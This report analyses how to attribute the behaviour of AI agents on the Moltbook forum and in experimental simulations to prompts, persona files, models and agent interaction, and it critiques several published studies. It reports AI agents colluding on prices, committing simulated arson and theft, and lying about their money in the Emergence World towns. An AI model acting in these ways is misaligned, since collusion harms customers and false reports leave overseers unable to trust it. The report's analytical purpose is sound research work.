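They conclude that hard limits and steps in the checklist agents execute change behaviour, while soft advice does not. Their main example is upvoting, which *skill.md* had always encouraged. When it was not a step in the checklist, 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. After the March checklist told agents to upvote everything they genuinely enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

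The explanation is plausible because the model receives a checklist step as part of its current task, whereas advice in a reference document may not be in the prompt when the agent visits the forum.

Examples in the instructions may also work as defaults. Every posting example in the 41 archived copies used the main community, m/general, and 63.4% of all posts ended up there. Automated spam for minting cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general, but without it the community would still hold about 38% of the remaining posts. If an owner never thought about where the agent should post, the sample code may have determined where it did.

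### How much the before-and-after figures show

Agents fetch the file and follow it, so there is little doubt that the platform influences them. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, because each change applied to the whole site. There was no unaffected group for comparison, and the effects of each change are mixed with those of anything else that happened in the same fortnight.

The 88% fall in average actions per newcomer after the newcomer caps is the clearest case. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the caps to 68,629 in the week after, so the comparison is between two different populations. The caps allowed three posts and 20 comments on the first day. Average posts went from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the cap of three, so the limit can't have held for everyone. Subtracting posts from total actions leaves about 29 comments per newcomer before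 the caps and 0.4 after, and a cap of 20 comments doesn't explain an average that low.

A different kind of newcomer might explain the low level of commenting. In *MoltNet*, a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 token-minting posts on 9 February, 96% of everything published that day. Accounts that joined that week to mint tokens had little reason to comment.

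The same burst inflates the "before" figure for the crypto ban. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posting peaked on 11 and 12 February, in the week before the ban. Crypto posts in the main community then fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that posts about everything else fell by about 79%. If crypto posts had declined at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167, which suggests that the ban removed closer to a fifth of them than four-fifths.

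The ban may have worked slowly, since crypto's share was down to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. The share then jumped to 53.1% after the site introduced the puzzles and loosened the rules on following, but the data can't separate the effects of these two changes because they came together. The theory about checklists also has a problem, because the "filter" was a sentence in *skill.md*, the reference document. If it worked, agents do not ignore everything outside the checklist.

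The 48% fall in March started from the surge that followed the February changes, so part of it may be the surge subsiding. The date of the checklist change is also uncertain. The researchers put it at about 1 March but split their data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new checklist. The "before" figure therefore probably includes some days under the new checklist, which could make the measured effect too small.

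The new checklist was also a good test of whether agents follow its steps. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the "#1 priority", but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also newly told agents to upvote, but the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly, while the share of comments with upvotes rose by 0.4 percentage points. That rise is the only evidence so far that an explicit step is enough, though four days is a short time.

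Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute whatever stayed the same through all six changes, such as the agents' agreeable tone, to the underlying model. But none of the changes addressed tone, so it would have stayed the same whether it came from the model or from a default persona file that most owners left unchanged.

### What owners contribute

The Passau study also compared agents' profiles with the Twitter profiles of the people who had claimed them. On average, only 1.9% of the distinct words in a pair of profiles appeared in both. Owners described themselves with words like "founder" and "crypto", while agents tended to use "AI assistant" and "helpful". Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the owner's identity has no measurable effect on the agent's behaviour.

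This measure easily produces low scores. Two ten-word profiles that share one word score about 5%. Also, 71.1% of the owners had neither a profile picture nor a description, and if the average includes them, they pull it towards zero.

*MoltNet* compared agents' posts and comments with their declared personas, the public descriptions they had on the site. The researchers converted the texts into numerical representations of meaning and checked whether each post or comment was closer to its author's description than 95% of randomly matched pairs were to each other. By chance, 5% would pass, and 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments did. Average similarity fell from 0.509 after an agent's first day to 0.476 after its seventh.

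The drift continued after social rewards. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. Feng, Huang and colleagues think that the upvotes caused this. They may have, but new agents often begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles the agent's description, so the resemblance would decline somewhat even without upvotes.

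An agent can also drift from its declared persona while still doing what its owner wants. Token-minting posts make up 57.2% of the *MoltNet* dataset, and they follow a fixed, machine-readable format that doesn't resemble any agent's self-description. If an owner told an agent to mint tokens all day, the agent would be scored as having abandoned its persona even though it followed its instructions exactly.

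Neither study examined private persona files. Luo and colleagues explain that these files stay on the owner's side, and that the agent writes its own short Moltbook profile from them when it registers. Low overlap between that profile and the owner's Twitter description therefore doesn't show that the persona file had no effect. The file may influence an agent's manner more than its vocabulary. For example, an instruction to disagree with everyone would affect every comment the agent wrote without giving it any words in common with its owner. When Wilson and colleagues varied only the persona file, average length ranged from 9 to 261 words, a difference that can't be detected by comparing profiles.

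Comparing what owners and agents write gives more evidence of a link. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets and found significant correlations on 37 of 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.067 across all 43 features, but in earlier research they cite, the consistency of one person's style across two platforms was only about 0.10 to 0.15. Overall similarity was 0.288 for true agent-owner pairs and 0.205 for random ones.

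The pattern was about as strong in the half of the sample whose agents had no public profile text. This suggests that owners influence their agents in other ways, such as through private files, memory or everyday conversation, but the study doesn't show which. Luo and colleagues collected each owner's latest tweets up to 7 February, including any written after the agent joined. Their data therefore don't fully support their argument that the agents cannot have influenced the tweets because the tweets came first. Some owners may also have written their agent's posts themselves, although most of the correlations remained when the researchers excluded up to a fifth of the accounts as possibly human-run.

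These averages are little help in attributing a particular post. Most owners may have little influence on what their agents write while one dictates a manifesto, so the investigator still has to ask for the files of the owner whose agent posted it.

### An inventory for the sourdough agent

Suppose the operator of the sourdough agent hands over everything she has. The inventory might look like this.

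| Input | What it contained | Who controlled it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model that likes elaborate role-play | Developer | Model version in the run log |
| System prompt | General rules; nothing about religion or labelling jokes | Makers of the agent software | Saved copy of the assembled prompt |
| Persona file | Default text plus "loves puns and ceremony", from a set-up question | Software makers and operator | Dated backup |
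| Platform instructions | A checklist step to welcome new agents | Forum's owner | Archived page from the day before |
| Tools and permissions | Can post and build web pages; cannot use her email | Operator; the forum sets posting limits | Settings file and tool log |
| Seeded content | A newsletter joke about worshipping the sourdough starter | A member of the baking group | File dated two weeks earlier; log shows the agent opened it at 2:03 a.m. |
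| Live prompts | "Grow our community" at 10 p.m.; a timer message at 2 a.m. | Operator | Session transcript |
| Selection of outputs | A screenshot of the creed, but none of the 11 recipe posts | Operator | The agent's full posting history |

The idea of worship came from a human source, the newsletter, and the operator's answer to a set-up question may account for the ceremony. If an account leaves out the newsletter, the church looks like the agent's invention. The screenshot also misrepresents the night, because the agent mostly posted recipes.

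No entry mentions deacons or a note explaining that the church is a joke, so these are the parts most likely to be the agent's own, unless it got them from a thread it read on the forum, which should appear in the log. The religion itself is now more likely to have come from the newsletter's author, who may never have used an AI agent, than from the operator. Still, we know from the log only that the agent opened the newsletter before it founded the church, and it might have founded one anyway.

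## Testing attribution by changing the goal, the prompt or the interaction

To find out whether the newsletter led the agent to found the sourdough church, someone would have to rerun the night many times, both with and without the newsletter. If the agent founds a church just as often without it, the newsletter probably wasn't the cause.

In a counterfactual test, an outcome is attributable to an input to the extent that the outcome changes when only that input changes. Chance affects what a language model writes, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from comparing how often the outcome occurs over many runs with the input and over many runs without it.

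The test counts more things as causes than people usually do. For example, the church would not have existed without electricity, but nobody attributes it to the power company. An investigator therefore has to test alternatives that someone might realistically have chosen, such as a plainer goal or a different model.

Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause that has a substitute. Suppose the agent could have got the idea of a church from either the newsletter or a forum thread about Crustafarianism. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other is still there, so each looks irrelevant, even though removing both would have prevented the church. The investigator therefore has to change inputs together as well as one at a time.

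### Which runs to compare

| Change | Keep the same | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestive goal ("build a community with its own rituals") to a plainer one ("find new members") | Model, files, tools, other agents | The operator's wording contributed |
| Agents together to agents alone | Number of agents, their goals and files | Contact between agents contributed |
| One model to another | Every file, tool and instruction | Training contributed |
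| Persona file on to off | Model, goal, tools, other agents | The persona file contributed |

The comparison between agents together and agents alone is the easiest to get wrong. Forty agents on a forum have forty chances to think of a church, so they should be compared with forty agents working separately. Agents working alone also have less to read. An experimenter can correct for this by giving each of them a recording of posts from an earlier run, which it can read but not interact with. If churches are just as common with the recording as on the live forum, the agents needed posts to read but didn't need to interact.

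Each comparison needs many runs, and forty agents sharing a forum count as one run. If one agent founds a church, the others read about it, so their conversions aren't independent evidence. Rare outcomes need the most runs. An outcome that occurs in 2% of runs will be absent from about two-thirds of experiments with 20 runs.

The changes to Moltbook's instruction files were natural experiments of this kind, but weaker ones, because much else on the site changed in the same weeks.

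### When two causes need each other

Suppose an experimenter runs groups of agents many times and records how often a religion appears. These rates are invented.

| | Agents alone | Agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goal | 2% | 6% |
| Suggestive goal | 10% | 50% |

Combining the suggestive goal with interaction raises the rate by 48 percentage points compared with having neither. The goal alone adds 8 points and interaction alone adds 4. The other 36 points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the suggestive goal leads an agent to propose a ritual, but the proposal usually fails unless other agents are there to join in.

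Someone can rightly credit the operator because the rate would have been 6% without the suggestive goal, or the agents because it would have been 10% without the interaction. In 100 runs with both inputs there are about 50 religions. At most 6 of them would have appeared without the suggestive goal, so at least 44 (88%) needed it. By the same reasoning, at least 40 (80%) needed the interaction. The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the religions needed both.

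People often want shares that add up to the total effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, provides them by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be introduced. The suggestive goal adds 8 points if it comes first and 44 if it comes second, for an average of 26. The interaction adds 4 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 22, which brings the total to 48.

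That division is a convention. It gives each input half of the 36 shared points, but the four rates don't require an equal split. One could instead split the shared points in proportion to each input's effect alone, which is 8 points to 4. The goal would then get 32 points in total and the interaction 16. Both divisions fit every run the experimenter did, and no number of further runs could show that either is correct. The equal split follows from principles of fair division that the Shapley value assumes, which may be sensible for sharing out money but don't measure anything about the agents.

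Even the figure of 36 points depends on the assumption that the two effects add. The suggestive goal multiplies the starting rate by five and the interaction multiplies it by three. If the effects were expected to multiply, the two together would produce a rate of 30%, leaving only 20 points to attribute to the combination. It is safest to report all four rates and the number of runs behind them. With 20 runs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 36 points would run from about 8 to 64. With 100 runs in each, it would run from about 23 to 49.

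Four of the 13 agents that Wilson and colleagues put on Moltbook formed a two-by-two design. The researchers varied whether an agent acted on its own judgement or had to check every action first, and whether it kept its memory between sessions. They counted how many communities each agent took part in.

| | Memory kept | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 8 | 5 |
| Checks every action | 4 | 11 |

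Compared with the free agent that kept its memory, the agent with checks visited 4 fewer communities, the agent with its memory wiped visited 3 fewer, and the agent with both changes visited 3 more. A Shapley split would credit the checks with 1 extra community and the wiped memory with 2, even though each change alone reduced the number visited. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't get attached to a few favourite communities. But the other agent without memory visited only five, so that can't be the whole explanation. Each condition had only one agent, so the pattern could also be chance.

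### What agents add by interacting

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early experiment on groups of language-model agents, put 25 of them in a simulated town. The researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a party and left the agents to spread the invitation themselves. Without that wish there would presumably have been no party, and if the agents had been unable to talk, nobody but the host would have heard about it. In their summary of the study, Wilson and colleagues attribute its social behaviour mainly to the agents' memory and reflection and less to their initial prompts. That may be true of how the news spread, but the idea of a party came from the researchers.

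Researchers planted much less in a later experiment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices and its own scores.

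The researchers supplied the letters, the reward for matching and an instruction to consider the history of play. They did not tell the agents that they belonged to a population, and no reward depended on the whole group agreeing. Even so, every population settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds per agent. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

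The agents were given the goal of matching a partner, but the shared convention was emergent. All four models produced a convention, so the choice of model had little to do with whether one formed. A simple mathematical model of the game also produces one, using agents that only remember past words and use them to guess what the next partner will choose. The reward and the memory therefore probably explain most of why a convention forms.

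Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed from model to model. The order of the list can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled it for each agent in every round. When given the whole alphabet, agents with no memory of earlier rounds overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the populations. With A removed, two of the models had no detectable preference on their first move, but populations of the same models still favoured particular letters.

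Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even when its members are not. To see how, they reduced the game to two letters. Agents that matched their partner in the first round kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A preference for one letter appeared by the third round. After one history of two failures, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two rates would have been equal if the agents had treated the letters alike.

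This explains the result but weakens the headline claim, because the lopsided response belongs to the individual model. An experimenter could reveal it by showing a single agent an invented history. The agents looked unbiased alone because the researchers had tested them with an empty memory. Interaction gave them histories that brought out the bias, and repetition spread it through the group. So the winning letter is another outcome that requires both a trained disposition and contact with other agents.

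The researchers also added a few agents that always chose a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. An observer who saw only the final state would find every agent using the same letter and nobody instructing the majority to do so, even though the researchers had caused the change by fixing the behaviour of a few agents. Reversing a popular convention took a larger group than reversing an unpopular one, so the original agents' leanings still mattered.

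### How the wording of a goal changes prices

Pricing is a good setting for testing the effect of a prompt's wording, because economists can calculate the prices that competition should produce. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote down plans and insights to read in the next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

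The researchers gave each agent its production cost, a price that no customer would exceed, and the goal of maximising the user's long-run profit. They did not tell it to collude, to retaliate against price cuts or to avoid price wars. They also did not tell it that its rival was a computer program. The more recent *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the phenomenon they were looking for as high prices that arise "without explicit human design to collude". This description still allows for many other kinds of human influence.

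The experiment used 21 markets for each of two prompt wordings. The first reminded the agent not to do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both. They were much higher with the first wording, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. With the second they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

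When the researchers asked new agents whether a lower price would sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials with each wording. The remark about undercutting therefore did not teach the agents anything, but the wording apparently changed what they paid attention to.

The gap between the two sets of prices is attributable to the wording, since nothing else differed. The rise above the competitive level is harder to attribute because it happened with both wordings, and both included the goal of long-run profit. Economists have long known that firms can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects a price cut to provoke retaliation. An agent told to think about the long run may therefore set high prices because of the goal it was given. The goal could be a large part of the cause even though it is not an instruction to collude, just as it would not be one for a human manager.

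Fish and colleagues came closest to testing this when they changed the second wording to say that profit now is always better than profit later. In theory, impatient firms have less reason to fear retaliation and should compete harder. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 before the change. Plans written under the new wording were also 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. These effects would have been hard to predict from reading the instruction. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents dwell on it.

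The researchers also tested a single agent in a market with no rival. In all three GPT-4 runs, it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds. This shows that the model can set prices well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because removing the rival also removes the competition. A closer comparison would keep the rival's product on sale at prices recorded from another run, so that the rival could not react to the agent.

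Mixed markets provide better evidence of interaction. An agent with the first wording charged less when it faced an agent with the second wording than when it faced one with its own. Its prices therefore depended partly on another operator's instruction to its agent. The agent with the second wording charged less still and earned more. A shopkeeper who used the first wording could sincerely say that she wanted only to make a profit, even though a competitor's prompt affected what her customers paid.

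The researchers also reset a market to an earlier round, replaced the agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again, which can't be done with human subjects. Over 3,024 such resets, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Replacing the plan with a sentence recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Each reset also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, but that can't be the main explanation, because the notes were erased in both versions and prices moved in opposite directions.

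This is good evidence that the agents' plans affected their prices. It is less certain how much of the overall rise came from fear of price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first wording with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, so the effect was not limited to an old model. In auctions, however, whether the agents kept bids low depended largely on a phrase in the operator's prompt. When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, agents often bid well below what the item was worth to them and earned an average profit of 11.5% of its value. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid close to the full value and earned 0.6%.

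### Changing the persona or the model

In their Moltbook experiment, Wilson and colleagues changed the persona file, the model and the operating rules one at a time. Every agent followed the same checklist at each session: answer replies, find three interesting posts, comment, upvote what it liked and follow agents whose work it had upvoted several times. The checklist therefore required the agents to socialise, but did not specify which posts to pick or how to write about them.

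Persona files made the largest difference to style. An agent with an argumentative persona used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the agent with the default file. Average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the persona agents, from 96 to 216 across the four substituted models, and from 66 to 93 across the four sets of rules. The researchers conclude that the persona is the "dominant behavioral lever".

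But the size of a range depends on how extreme the settings are. The researchers had instructed the nine-word agent to speak rarely and with certainty. Two milder personas might have differed less than two models, and a rule limiting every comment to five words would have made the rules seem to matter most. The experiment shows that a persona file *can* outweigh the model, but not that persona files usually do so on Moltbook, where many owners may never have edited theirs.

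Some comparisons with the default agent also changed more than one input. Only the default agent and the persona agents received the timer message about personality. The model agents received an instruction simply to engage with the platform, and the rules agents received one to follow their operating rules. All four model agents disagreed more often than the default agent, and all four rules agents disagreed less often. The different messages could partly explain either result. Comparisons within each group avoid this problem.

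The researchers did not combine different personas with different models, so the study can't show whether an argumentative persona affects one model more than another. Every agent was also on the live forum, so there was no group of isolated agents to compare against to measure the effect of being among other agents.

A simulation by the company Emergence AI produced much larger differences between models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town, each with ten agents, which ran for 15 days. Four towns used one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All five had the same map, rules, ten roles, starting money and tools. The table combines the company's figures with crime counts for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without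 Supervision* (Yetman, 2026).

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arsons | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |

Only the model differed between the first four towns, so if these runs are typical, the choice of model made a very large difference. The table shows one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration several times with broadly the same result, but they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They also warn that these are the companies' cheaper models.

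How well a model does also depends on which outcome is measured. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Its agents claimed 18 times to have no money when the town's records showed that they did.

Nobody supervised the agents from day to day, but their prompts ran to several pages. According to the prompts, an agent would die if its energy reached zero. Agents also needed influence, and the prompts listed ways to restore it, including asserting social dominance by punching or intimidating others. The same passage described violence as a crime. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime and reserved the tool for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role description included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations as a means.

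The designers also supplied part of the government. They built the town hall, set the 70% threshold for passing a proposal and made participation a constitutional duty. Akkil and colleagues describe the laws that the Claude agents passed on the first day as spontaneous. Their first example is a tax on inaction proposed by an agent named Flora, but Flora's role description included an instruction to push for taxes and a statement that the economy should punish inaction. It would be fairer to credit the agents with drafting and voting for the tax. None of the other towns with the same role descriptions built up as large a body of law, so the model mattered here too.

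At one point Akkil and colleagues argue that if a town has a lot of crime under the same rules as the others, the tendency to coerce others is attributable to the model rather than to the environment. This doesn't follow, because holding the prompt fixed shows that the models respond differently to it, not that the prompt had no effect. The experiment fills in only the bottom row of the two-by-two above. The missing row is a set of towns whose prompt doesn't mention punching as a way to gain influence. If the Gemini town were peaceful under that prompt, its crime in the original experiment would have required both the model and the original prompt.

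### Changing an agent's company

In the mixed town, the same models had different neighbours and committed crimes at different rates. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it.

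The fall in Grok's crime is large, but the other agents weren't the only thing that changed. In its own town Grok played all ten roles, including the one that called for physical confrontation. In the mixed town it played three, and a Gemini agent had the confrontational role. Comparing the same three Grok characters in both towns would isolate the effect of the other agents, and the logs that the researchers released should make this possible. The explanation is also inconsistent, because the paper attributes Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority but describes the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a high-violation majority. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes there.

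The increase for Claude comes from a single agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, and committed no other offences in 4,122 actions. In the all-Claude town Kade committed none in 1,826 actions, but an agent offending at the mixed town's rate would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none in that many actions. The order of events is better evidence than the rates, since Kade retaliated against the agent that had burned its home.

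It isn't clear that Kade's norms drifted. Kade might always have been disposed to retaliate against an arsonist but never have met one before. To test this, the researchers could move Kade, with its memories, to a peaceful town. If it kept stealing there, its behaviour would have changed lastingly, whereas if it stopped, the thefts were a response to Flora.

### The objection that no prompt is neutral

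These tests can seem to depend on a neutral baseline prompt, and critics reasonably doubt that one exists. The default agent on Moltbook had a persona file with an instruction to have opinions. The plainest pricing prompt labelled long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". Removing the task doesn't help much, because the agent's behaviour then reflects whatever the model's training favours.

The critics are right that no prompt is neutral, but the test only needs two prompts that differ in a known way, and its result applies only to that pair. For example, "the suggestive goal raised the rate from 6% to 50%" is a complete finding if the report includes both goals. The 44-point difference can't be attributed to the suggestive goal alone, because another plain goal might have produced a rate of 15% instead of 6%.

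An experimenter can test how much the baseline prompt matters by using several. For example, twenty people who don't know what the experiment is about could each write a plain request for new members. If religions appear under nearly all twenty requests, no particular phrase explains them, but if they appear under only two, the wording of those two is worth examining closely. The pricing experiments partly did this, and prices stayed high under three wordings and a change of model. In the auctions, low bids disappeared when one phrase was changed. The claim that agents keep prices high without being asked is therefore much stronger than the claim that they keep bids low without being asked.

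If religions keep appearing across twenty wordings of a request for new members, the experimenter can say that they don't depend on how the operator phrased the request. But every version still asks for new members, and probably leaves the agent with the same tools. To find out whether the religions depend on the operator wanting members, the experimenter would need to make a different request, such as asking the agent to sort the group's recipes.

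Nobody can rewind a public forum to repeat a run exactly, and Akkil and colleagues note that exact repeats also depend on companies keeping old models available. A realistic test of the sourdough church would use a private copy of the forum, filled with the posts the agent read that night. A hundred runs with the newsletter and a hundred without it, all using the same model and files, would show whether the newsletter's joke about worshipping the starter made a church more likely.

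## Inferring human prompting from public traces

An outsider usually can't run that experiment on a real case, because the operator's files and transcripts are private. For an agent on Moltbook, the public record consists of its posts and comments, their timestamps, its profile and the Twitter account that claimed it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, is probably the most ambitious attempt to infer human involvement from this record. Li analysed the forum's first fortnight and concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This analysis is the main evidence for the common claim that people were behind Moltbook's strangest episodes.

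### From posting times to a label

The method relies on the heartbeat, the schedule on which an agent wakes. If an agent wakes every four hours and nobody interferes, its posts should be evenly spaced, but a person can prompt it at any moment and make the spacing irregular. Li measures this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If its intervals typically differ from their average by about 30%, it scores about 0.3. Dividing by the mean allows agents that post hourly to be compared with agents that post daily.

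Agents below 0.5 count as autonomous, agents above 1.0 count as human-influenced, and those in between are ambiguous. The calculation excludes comments, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and intervals of less than a second, which probably come from duplicate submissions. Requiring at least five posts per agent excluded 82% of the 55,932 agents in the data and left 9,838. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

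Li checked whether two other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing. One was content, such as promotional language, phrases reporting a completed task and laboured talk about being an AI. The other was the owner's Twitter account, for example whether it had any followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li concludes that the three signals capture separate dimensions of human influence. That is possible, but the lack of association could also mean that some of the signals don't indicate human influence at all.

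### The first posters of six themes

Li then looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment and treated its author's timing label as evidence of where the theme came from. Li also compared how common each theme was before Moltbook shut down around the end of January and after it restarted on 3 February. Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if its first author scored above 1.0 or if its share of content more than halved after the restart. Themes that matched the platform's own suggestions formed a separate category.

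| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | No label | 3.9-fold | Suggested by platform |
| Secret languages | No label | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

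Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this result is about what one would expect if timing had nothing to do with who starts a theme. Only four of the first authors had a timing label, and so few agents count as autonomous that four chosen at random would all fall outside that group about half the time (0.847 to the fourth power is 0.51). At least three would be in the human-influenced group 39% of the time.

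The falls after the restart are not much better evidence, because all six themes declined. "My human", which Li attributes to the platform, fell more steeply than three of the four themes attributed to people. Perhaps the novelty had worn off, or a different mix of agents had come back. Over roughly the same period, the share of casual social posts fell by 59.8% and the share of technical posts rose by a third.

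The keywords are also very broad. "Existence" counts towards consciousness and "humans are" counts towards hostility, so a post reading "my humans are lovely" would qualify as anti-human. The earliest match for consciousness was a post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks a person probably wrote it, since an "untrained system" would be unlikely to, but today's language models are trained and write such posts easily. Being the first of 14,783 matches also doesn't make it the source of the later ones. Szeider found that some models turn to the topic of their own consciousness when nobody gives them a task.

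The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 prophet seats remained. Li considers the post's absurdity and specific numbers hallmarks of human creativity, though a model can imitate both. The timing label doesn't help much here because it describes an account over two weeks, not a single post on 29 January. Irregular posting over the following days is compatible with the owner having dictated that post or having been asleep, as Memeothy's human claimed.

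Li also notes that 91% of the matches were top-level posts, not replies, and treats this as a sign of human broadcasting. However, the dataset contains every post and only 11.6% of the comments, so replies were bound to be scarce.

The verdict on "my human" is the most convincing of the six, and it doesn't depend on timing. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so Li could match the phrase to a public instruction. Even when an operator's prompt is hidden, the platform's part of the prompt may be public. Comparing posts with it is a simple check that investigators should do first.

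### How an unprompted agent can look irregular

The label is reliable only if unprompted agents post at regular intervals. The calculations below, which are original to this report, apply the formula to invented agents that nobody prompts.

Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts on each visit with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is √(1 − *p*), however long the agent sleeps between visits. It is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than 75% of its visits.

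Few agents that decide for themselves whether to post would post that often. An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, which is ambiguous. The measure therefore makes an agent that posts mechanically on every visit look more autonomous than one that sometimes decides not to post.

A change of schedule has a larger effect. Suppose an agent posts at ten four-hour intervals and then at forty half-hour intervals. The mean interval is 1.2 hours and the standard deviation is 1.4 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 1.17 and the agent counts as human-influenced. Moltbook made this change on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied. Some agents may have kept the old rule in their own heartbeat lists, so nobody knows how many switched.

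| What the unprompted agent does | Coefficient | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on 80% of regular visits | 0.45 | Autonomous |
| Posts on 50% of regular visits | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts on 10% of regular visits | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Posts at ten four-hour intervals, then forty half-hour intervals | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour, on a laptop that its owner shuts for 12 hours each night | 2.35 | Human-influenced |

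The measure can also make a human-prompted account look autonomous. An account that posts at completely random moments, as a person might, has a true coefficient of variation of 1. But if it has made only five posts, which give four intervals, it has a 13% to 20% chance of scoring below 0.5 and being classified as autonomous, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the analyst uses.

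Moltbook's busiest accounts are an example of irregular automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated coefficients for the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study in March. They classed a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the agents reached it. Yet these agents had median intervals of less than four minutes between actions, and the most active one performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person could do that by hand, and a language model could hardly write that fast, so a script was probably submitting text in batches. The intervals vary so much because the accounts act in rapid bursts and then go quiet.

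This isn't an exact test of Li's labels, because the Passau researchers combined posts with comments and chose agents for being unusually active. Also, 26% of their intervals were under a second, and Li would have dropped these. Still, their results clearly show that irregular activity doesn't require a human at the keyboard, although the times alone can't rule out that a person launched the script before each burst.

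### The shutdown as a test

Since the other signals didn't agree with the timing, Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access key. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that agents with irregular timing had attentive operators who quickly restored their access.

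The 36.9% doesn't match the rest of the paper, in which 54.8% of classifiable agents are irregular. It may be left over from an earlier version that covered ten days. The difference would still be large with the higher figure, but the shutdown could have produced it. Li doesn't describe removing the outage from the intervals between posts. By the same arithmetic, an agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight except for one 44-hour gap would score 1.02. With fewer posts it would still score above 1.0, so any agent on this schedule that posted on both sides of the shutdown would count as human-influenced, despite its regularity.

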